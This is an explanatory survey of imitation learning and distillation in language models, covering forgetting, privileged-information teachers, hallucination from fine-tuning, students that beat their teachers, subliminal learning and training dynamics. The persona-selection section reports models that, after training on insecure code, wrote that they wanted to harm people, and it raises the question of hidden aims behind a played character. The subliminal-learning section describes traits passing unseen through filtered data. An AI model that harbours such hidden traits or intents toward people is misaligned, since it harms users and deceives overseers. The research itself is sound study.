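In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, so the result does not depend on one badly chosen learning rate.

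Training on answers the current model writes, rather than the reward, seems to protect old abilities. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on correct answers the models had written before training began. The same pass-or-fail reward selected those answers, yet the models forgot a great deal. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of using the model's own text separately from the effect of using wrong answers as negative examples. An online method that trained only on the current model's correct answers retained old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method with negative examples behaved like SFT. The KL penalty is not the main cause either. Shenfeld and colleagues used none, and removing it made little difference for Chen and colleagues, except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions.

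The direction of KL gives a less consistent answer. Chen and colleagues simulated a policy that had to cover an old peak and a new one. When the policy was a single bell curve, reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than forward KL, reducing overlap with the old peak by 0.70 compared with 0.64. When the policy already had two peaks, forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second peak and left the first mostly unchanged. If the new peak was far enough away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

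Fresh training data explains more of the reduction in forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, ordinary SFT on the correct answers caused little or no forgetting. This method keeps the SFT loss and changes only how recently the model wrote its training text, so the result is strong evidence that the loss does not cause the forgetting.

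Shenfeld and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point on the new task, measured by KL(S₀ ‖ S). In a small image-classification experiment, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. For language models the figure was 71%. In the image experiment they could also calculate which correct labels were closest to the model's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so a model can keep its abilities without generating its own training data.

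They also prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. In the three-answer example, this is (0, 0.6, 0.4), which has a KL of 0.69. The policy (0, 1, 0) is also always correct, but its KL is 1.20. The proof assumes a simpler family of policies than neural networks. It also uses KL(S ‖ S₀) as the distance, the opposite direction from their forgetting measure, though both directions predicted forgetting well in the image experiment.

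This theory doesn't easily explain why the models forgot after training on their own early answers. Those answers, once filtered, are samples from the closest always-correct policy, so SFT on them should have caused little forgetting. Overfitting is a likely reason, because training made two passes over at most five responses per prompt. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned the new task less well.

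Distance from the starting model also predicts forgetting less reliably in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the correlation was 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points after SFT on its own answers to general knowledge questions, with an estimated KL of 3.0. After GRPO on Countdown, the same model lost only 0.9 points, with a KL of 34.9. KL values from different tasks may not be comparable because responses differ in length and format, but a general law of forgetting would have to account for those differences.

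The best-supported explanation is therefore that training does less damage when the text is close to what the current model would write. On-policy sampling ensures this, and a well-matched teacher can provide such text offline. This would also explain why SFT on the outputs of a teacher made from the student's own base model caused so little forgetting in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

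## What goes wrong when the teacher knows more than the student?

When a teacher acts on information the student can't see, the student learns to act as if it had that information. Adding demonstrations or using a larger student doesn't fix this, because a student can copy the teacher's words perfectly and still be wrong.

Suppose a shop's support agent answers the question "When will my parcel arrive?" by looking at the order record. The record shows one of five days, all equally common. The agent names the right day 99% of the time, offers to check 1% of the time and almost never names a wrong day. A developer then fine-tunes a model on the questions and answers but leaves out the records. With z for the hidden record, the policy that minimises the next-token loss is the teacher's policy averaged over everything z might be:

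S(a | s) = Σ P(z | s) × T(a | s, z), summed over z.

The student therefore names each day about 20% of the time. It sounds as sure as the agent did but is right only one time in five. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for behaviour cloning assumes that the reward depends only on states and actions the student can see, so it does not cover this case, where the reward also depends on the record.

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that drawing from this average is the same as guessing z and then acting as if one had observed it. The student's token probabilities are accurate, at 20% for each day, but its text expresses no doubt. A difference in skill can cause the same problem. If the teacher is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, a student that is bad at it will learn to use one just as rarely. When the student knows more than the teacher,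 it makes the opposite error and asks for information it does not need.

### When a guess becomes evidence

Suppose the student has answered "Thursday" and the customer asks, "So should I stay at home on Thursday?" In the training data, agents who said "Thursday" had almost always read it in the record. A model that predicts such conversations well will therefore treat its own "Thursday" as strong evidence about the record, and answer yes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

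The remedy is to treat the student's own action as an intervention, written do(a). The student chose the action without seeing z, so the choice carries no information about z. If o is what the student observes after acting, the two ways of updating are

- action as evidence: P(z | a, o) ∝ P(z) × P(a | z) × P(o | z, a);
- action as intervention: P(z | do(a), o) ∝ P(z) × P(o | z, a).

The second leaves out P(a | z), the probability that an informed teacher would have taken the action. The student can still learn from the action's result.

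Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A teacher who knows which is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the student tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is best falls from 20% to 8%. If it treats the choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, because the choice multiplies the odds of machine 3 against any other by six, while the failure only divides them by three.

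In two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each, the student that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine. The student that treated them as interventions was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation shows why the mistake persists.

Ortega and colleagues train a student to treat its actions as interventions by letting it choose its own action and then having the teacher, who can see z, show what the teacher would have done. The loss compares the student's prediction with the teacher's action. This method closely resembles DAgger. DAgger becomes less useful as the student gets better at predicting the teacher, but when the teacher sees information hidden from the student, its feedback remains necessary however capable the student is and however much data it has.

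Recorded demonstrations cannot replace this feedback. If the student's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Even if another recording begins with the student's action, it may come from a different z. Ortega and colleagues conclude that offline training needs extra assumptions about what the hidden information could be.

Ordinary on-policy distillation does not solve the problem either if the teacher sees only the text, because that teacher would also treat the student's "Thursday" as evidence. A teacher with the record would contradict that answer four times in five, so the student would learn not to rely on it, though it might still guess a day. Ortega and colleagues note that the harm is small when the conversation reveals most of the hidden information.

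### Does cloning teach a model to make things up?

The student can also lack a fact that the teacher has memorized. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that fine-tuning on such facts can cause hallucination, the confident statement of false information. In his example, reported by the news site The Decoder, a model is trained on a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the pretrained model has stored the answer, "Solo", the training reinforces giving answers it has stored. If it hasn't, the training reinforces giving a title anyway. Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's answers to hallucinate more for this reason.

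Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that such a student may learn to decline questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT declined them. People who write demonstrations cannot easily avoid either problem, since they don't know what the model knows. Schulman and Goldberg both favoured reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One reader asked why training all the weights would not store the missing fact. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models trained further by reinforcement learning. A third reader replied that SFT's advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model.

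### Testing the explanation

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and changed only the answers to questions unfamiliar to the base model. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. When the answers were spread evenly over the four letters, so were the predictions.

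Training a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions taught it to say this mainly when a test question was unfamiliar. Giving the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions did not have this effect. So when the model can't answer a question, it copies the kind of answer its training data gave to unfamiliar questions, as Schulman's argument predicts.

Kang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. They gave a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 60%. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also earned −3, it learned to guess. Reinforcement learning therefore helps only if guessing earns less on average than abstaining.

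Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. They counted a fact as unknown if Google's PaLM 2-S failed to produce it in 170 attempts. The model learned these facts slowly, and they did almost no harm if training stopped when performance on separate development questions peaked, but a lot of harm if it continued. A model trained only on unknown facts initially answered 95.6% of the test questions in the best-known category correctly, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. For a model trained only on well-known facts, the figure fell from 98.7% to 98.4%.

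This result is weaker evidence for Schulman's explanation, because the model lost answers it already had. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested whether cloning could cause that loss. They taught Qwen 2.5 models which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The models knew nothing about either kind, so if they were learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. With a million facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 percentage points, and the identifiers by at most 4.

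Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar stored ones. In a further test with 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like city names. This is good evidence about the loss of known facts, but weaker evidence about guessing on unfamiliar questions, which Kang and colleagues measured. A model might also learn to guess only when it sees a random identifier, which would leave its answers about real cities intact.

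Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (*Stick to What You Know*, 2026) tested the effect on ordinary instruction data. A stronger model split each training answer into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. If the base model, Qwen3-4B, could not recall a claim consistently, the stronger model removed it from the answer. In one experiment, the researchers varied the share of known claims in the training data but kept the prompts and the number of refusals the same. They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

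| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the rest | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused often. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, because that model's training data included refusals but no confident answers beyond its knowledge. Its accuracy improved, but it also gave far fewer correct facts. In a separate comparison, replacing the training answers with the base model's own unchecked responses, which may still contain false claims, did not reduce hallucination.

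### Imitators of ChatGPT

Imitation can also look more successful than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and factual question answering, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the errors in them.

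A larger base model helped, but more data of this kind hardly did. Training on a narrow task also worked much better. With about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples resembling one set of factual questions, the student's accuracy on that set quickly approached ChatGPT's. Given Gekhman and colleagues' later results, the examples may have worked partly by teaching the student to use facts it already had.

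Distillation from reasoning traces, the written working of a reasoning model, has since produced much larger gains in ability. For example, the small DeepSeek student that Zhang and colleagues examined came close to its teacher on AIME problems. A trace includes many of the intermediate steps that a short answer leaves out, so the student sees more of what the teacher used. Maths also depends less on stored facts than biography does. Base models have improved since 2023 too, so traces probably don't account for all of the gains. But if a trace includes a date that the student has never learned, copying it still trains the student to supply dates it doesn't know.

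### Showing the teacher the answer on purpose

On-policy self-distillation uses the information gap deliberately. The teacher is a copy of the student that also receives "privileged" information z, which the student will not have once deployed. Song and Zheng describe three versions from 2026. OPSD (Zhao and colleagues) gives the teacher a solution, SDFT (Shenfeld and colleagues) gives it a demonstration, and SDPO (Hübotter and colleagues) gives it feedback. None of them requires a stronger model. Training follows ordinary on-policy distillation, except that the teacher reads z before scoring the student's response. Each update changes the student's predictions and treats the teacher's as fixed.

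*VASPO* (2026) writes the standard loss as

loss = average over positions h of D( T(· | sₕ, z) ‖ S(· | sₕ) ),

where D is a measure of divergence. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses forward KL and caps each vocabulary item's contribution at 0.05. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses reverse KL. It also proposes an alternative in which the informed copy writes the text, and training improves both copies together through their shared weights.

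This is close to the remedy that Ortega and colleagues proposed, since the student acts and a teacher that can see z gives feedback. It can work well for maths because the solution follows from the problem, so a capable student can learn to find it without z. It can also teach facts from an article, because the article stays the same and the student can memorise it. The student can't work out or memorise the parcel records, which differ for every customer.

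In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues tested how the teacher's information affects learning from articles. The student reached 89% strict accuracy when the teacher saw both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when the teacher saw only the article. Both students trained on their own text, so the difference came from what the teacher saw. The answer evidently helped the teacher give better guidance, even though the article already contained the facts.

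The direction of KL affects what a student does when it can't work out z. In the parcel example, each possible record acts like a separate teacher. Forward KL leads the student to the ordinary average of the teachers' distributions, and reverse KL leads it to their geometric mean. The informed agent might, for example, give each wrong day a probability of 0.01%.

| Response | Agent with the record | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
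|---|---|---|---|
| Right day | 99% | 20% | 5% |
| Each wrong day | 0.01% | 20% | 5% |
| Offer to check | 1% | 1% | 76% |

Under reverse KL, the student mostly offers to check, because every other response has a very low probability under at least one record. The effect depends on how little probability the informed teacher gives to wrong days. If each wrong day had a probability of 1%, the student would offer to check only 7% of the time. Reverse KL can therefore encourage caution, but only if the teacher gives some probability to offering to check.

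Reported failures suggest that a student often does not benefit from a teacher that knows more than it does. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating. If a student checks its working at a given point 30% of the time, and a copy of it that has been given the answer does so 5% of the time, training discourages the check even though the student still needs it. This may be why, according to the review, the same privileged information helped instruction-tuned models but harmed models that reason at length.

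The best kind of hint is also unclear. The review ranks the final answer as the riskiest, but in one comparison it describes, the final answer alone kept the model close to its starting performance. A full demonstration gave the largest gains when responses had to be short, but the effect reversed when the model could write more. A method tested only on short responses could therefore look better than it is. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes other options, including a solution chosen by majority vote among the model's own attempts and a method that learns how much of a reference solution to reveal.

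Privileged information may also work by changing how the teacher writes. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that such teachers mainly switch a way of thinking on or off. One test is to show the teacher a solution to an unrelated problem. If the student improved as much as it does with a solution to the right problem, the solution's content could not be the reason.

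## What does the imitation picture leave out?

The imitation picture fits distillation from one model better than pretraining, because no single teacher wrote the pretraining text. It also leaves out how training changes the student's weights, because it compares only what the student and teacher write. Those changes can affect the student's behaviour on prompts unlike any in its training data.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

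Pretraining text comes from a vast number of people and programs, but we can still formally define one teacher, the policy that minimises the next-token loss. As with the hidden parcel records, this policy is an average. It averages all the writers' policies, weighting each by the probability that its writer produced the text so far. No actual writer follows this policy. To match it, a model has to infer who is writing and what that writer is likely to know.

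In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that predicting text can take more ability than its writers had. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that has read "8,633" must factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to do this for large primes, but he argued that better prediction still lowers the loss after a model has matched the writer's ability.

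People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person. Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who plays someone by guessing that person's errors. Guessing them correctly does not mean she is equally error-prone.

This matters for the theorem on log loss, which assumes that the student can represent its teacher. The formal teacher for the list of primes factors every number on it, although the people who wrote the list only multiplied numbers together. Pretraining is therefore almost certainly misspecified, however large the model.

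Yudkowsky further concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if models thought as humans do. Several readers accepted the argument about the loss but rejected this conclusion. One objected that the tasks people face also leave room for better-than-human performance. Another wrote that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, which leaves open what the trained model is. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction, noting that at the level where a model predicts tokens, a person predicts sensory data.

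Experiments on a chess model give the actress comparison some support. The model, Maia-2, predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make, mistakes included. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) selected positions where Maia-2 predicts a serious mistake at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal values. The classifiers' accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly changed with the rating.

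Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal values into moves, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, its accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The layer could have learned to do this from the low-rating examples, but most of the improvement remained when they trained it only on internal values from the highest rating. The model evidently contained the relevant information even when it played badly. But Maia-2 also learned from strong players, so the experiment does not show that its knowledge exceeded that of all its sources.

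### Imitating a mixture of writers

We can keep the idea of imitation if we replace the single teacher with many. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the average over writers, later training mainly changes how much weight each writer gets.

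This account helps to explain a surprising result. After researchers trained models to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, the models also wrote that they wanted to harm people. This did not happen when users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code.

Suppose 1% of the characters a model can simulate are malicious. A malicious character answers an ordinary request with insecure code half the time, and a well-meaning one does so 1% of the time. One insecure answer then raises the probability that the character is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of character would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%.

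Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, especially whether a model could have aims of its own behind the character it plays. We can't tell from the model's probabilities, since a model with its own aims and one that only simulates the character could produce the same ones. Having many writers to imitate matters less in distillation, where the teacher is often one model that reads the same text as the student.

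### What the token-by-token view adds

A theory of sequential decisions is useful even for plain text generation. Zhang and colleagues can treat each response as a single choice, which simplifies the statistics. But this does not give a practical way to make the choice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how the sequential view helps. Its best policy, G, multiplies the probability of each response under the reference model S₀ by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. We can write the same policy one token at a time:

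G(a | s) = S₀(a | s) × W(s, a) / W(s).

Here W(s, a) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways S₀ might finish the response after token a, and W(s) is the same average before the token is chosen. Using a network to estimate W avoids summing over every response.

For example, suppose S₀ is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. S₀ reaches a correct answer 50% of the time after the first token and 10% of the time after the second. If a correct answer earns 1 and β is 1, G chooses the first token 61% of the time. If β is 0.1 instead, that rises to 83%. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves that OVI's token-by-token updates can save an exponential amount of computation in a similar way.

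The sequential view also lets developers assign credit to single tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. OPD*, combine on-policy distillation with a reward for the final answer. For each token the student wrote, they calculate

credit = log(T/S) × rate of change of log S,

where T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token, and the rate is measured as the student's weights move in the direction that raises expected reward. A positive credit means that following the teacher more closely at this token should help, so the token gets more weight in training.

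Suppose the teacher gives two tokens in a wrong solution much lower probabilities than the student does. One token begins a mistaken step, and the other is a harmless choice of word. Moving towards higher reward lowers the first token's probability but doesn't change the second's, so the first gets extra weight while the second keeps its ordinary weight. A single reward for the whole response could not distinguish the two tokens by itself.

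### Tools bring back real dynamics

An agent that uses tools cannot reduce its work to choosing one piece of text, because it does not know what a search or a test will return. It would have to choose a plan that covers every possible result. If an agent runs ten commands and each has two possible outcomes, a complete plan has to specify 1,023 commands, while the transcript of one run contains only ten.

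Recorded demonstrations also contain less of what the student might need when the student is an agent. In plain text, anyone can work out the state that would follow a different token. For an agent that fixes software, someone has to run the alternative command to find out, which takes time and may permanently delete something. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still covers these agents because it allows random transitions, but methods that rely on known transitions do not apply.

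### Can a student do better than its teacher?

A student that closely copies its teacher cannot do much better than the teacher, because a small total variation distance between them limits how much return the student can gain as well as how much it can lose. The student can do much better only if it departs from the teacher in ways that increase return.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained to imitate chess players can outplay them. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the text of recorded games, without showing them the board or the rules. Three networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. When the networks almost always chose their most probable continuation, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it learned from.

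The improvement depends on how the student chooses its moves. If every player is equally likely to supply the move in each position, a student that matches the data earns the average of the players' rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the sampling temperature favours the most common moves, so the student in effect takes a majority vote of the players.

Suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and make one habitual mistake the rest of the time. The table shows how often the student finds the best move.

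| Sampling temperature | Each player makes a different mistake | All make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of the increase came from large gains in a few positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third network failed because its data were less diverse. In positions that recurred often, its dataset had less varied moves than the other two. The explanation is plausible but rests on only three datasets. The researchers also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no expert could.

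*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. With 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 student answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'.

A student can also beat its sources without sampling at a lower temperature if experts write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On an equal mix of questions from the two fields, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the text on their own field, a student that matches the text is right 78% of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, the student can beat both only if each expert tends to write a larger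 share of the text where that expert does better.

In a third route, the student combines facts from different experts when no single expert knows them all. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which country that town is in. This requires the student to generalise beyond its data, so a majority vote cannot explain it.

Recent distillation experiments have also produced students that outscored their teachers. With the credit method described above, a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 35.0 on maths tests, while its 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 34.1. Ordinary on-policy distillation left the student 9.7 points lower. But the credit method uses correct answers as well as the teacher's scores, so this student did not learn by imitation alone. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports that a modified form of on-policy distillation brought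 an 8-billion-parameter student to 76.1% across six tests. Its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 73.8%, and with ordinary on-policy distillation the student scored below that.

Even a weak teacher can be useful if the student also learns from another source. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned during pretraining from both ordinary text and a teacher's probabilities. With the right balance between the two, teachers that were smaller than the student or had trained on less text improved it.

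Reverse KL may help for the same reason as a low temperature. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) studies discrete diffusion models, which generate a sequence over several rounds of refinement instead of from left to right. The distilled students often beat their teachers, and the paper attributes this to the students concentrating on the main modes of the data while the teachers cover every mode. Concentration helps only when the main modes are good, as the shared mistake in the table shows.

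### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire something from its teacher that is not apparent in the training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
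2. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In one case, described in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), numbers from a teacher that preferred owls gave the student the same preference.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the teacher and student starting from the same model. We can illustrate it with a model that has two weights, u and v, both initially 0. Its output on number prompts is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises v to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student then learns by gradient descent to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so both rise to 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's number output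 and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

Let Δ be the small weight change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix describing how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The student's first gradient step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its dot product with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher's change. If the trait is a liking for owls and the student came from a different model, in which the same weight change reduces that liking, the same training on numbers would make the student dislike owls.

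Imitation theory does not rule out a student that likes owls, because its guarantee covers only prompts like those in the training data. A student with u = 1, v = 0 would match the teacher's numbers equally well without liking owls, and both are perfect copies under the theory. Whether training produces one or the other depends on the starting weights and the algorithm.

Strictly speaking, the argument covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the test to many steps in a small digit-recognition network and finds that the gradient alignment lasts.

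In language models, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but neither transferred when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

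In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found subliminal learning in a wider range of conditions. It occurred in a 160-million-parameter model even when they trained all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, data and architectures. A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it made a large difference when students trained on numbers. Among small models of one family, 97% of students that shared their teacher's starting model showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, and their median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

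With on-policy distillation, teachers built from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even when no animal appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss in one version of the method, the effect fell sharply, and in one pair of different-sized models it almost vanished. Much of this transfer is therefore ordinary imitation of probabilities, which filtering the text would not remove.

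### Changing one prediction changes others

The owl example also shows what is missing from theorems that treat training as choosing the best policy from a finite list. A neural network moves gradually from its starting weights, and every update affects many predictions at once. Hong and colleagues describe this for on-policy distillation. Leaving out a term that keeps the probabilities summing to 1, a small update changes the student's prediction after text x by

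learning rate × Σ K(x, s) × B(s), averaged over training positions s.

B(s) is the correction given by the teacher's feedback at position s, and K(x, s) measures how much the predictions at x and s depend on the same weights. In the owl example, K is 1 between the number prompt and the question about owls, because v affects both. If a student stores a separate table entry for each state, K is zero between different states, so training it on numbers could never change its preferences.

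Corrections can also cancel out. Suppose two positions would change one weight by +1 and −0.8. The average change is 0.1, but it would be 0.9 if both were positive. Hong and colleagues measure this as coherence, the squared size of the average change divided by the average squared size. Coherence is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, even though the corrections are the same size in both cases. They also measure how strongly the weights respond to each correction on its own. In some stalled runs, the gradients shrank while the student still disagreed substantially with its teacher.

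Hong and colleagues recommend training offline before training online. One reason to do so, which a count of demonstrations doesn't capture, is that offline training changes the weights that online training starts from. This changes both the text the student writes and how it responds to feedback on that text. They found a benefit even with up to 32 attempts allowed per problem.

The statistical theory remains useful because it shows how much return a student loses when training stops above the minimum loss. Work on learning dynamics helps explain why some runs stop further above that minimum than others. So far, this work relies on measuring networks during training, and its equations hold only for small updates, so they do not predict a student's final return.
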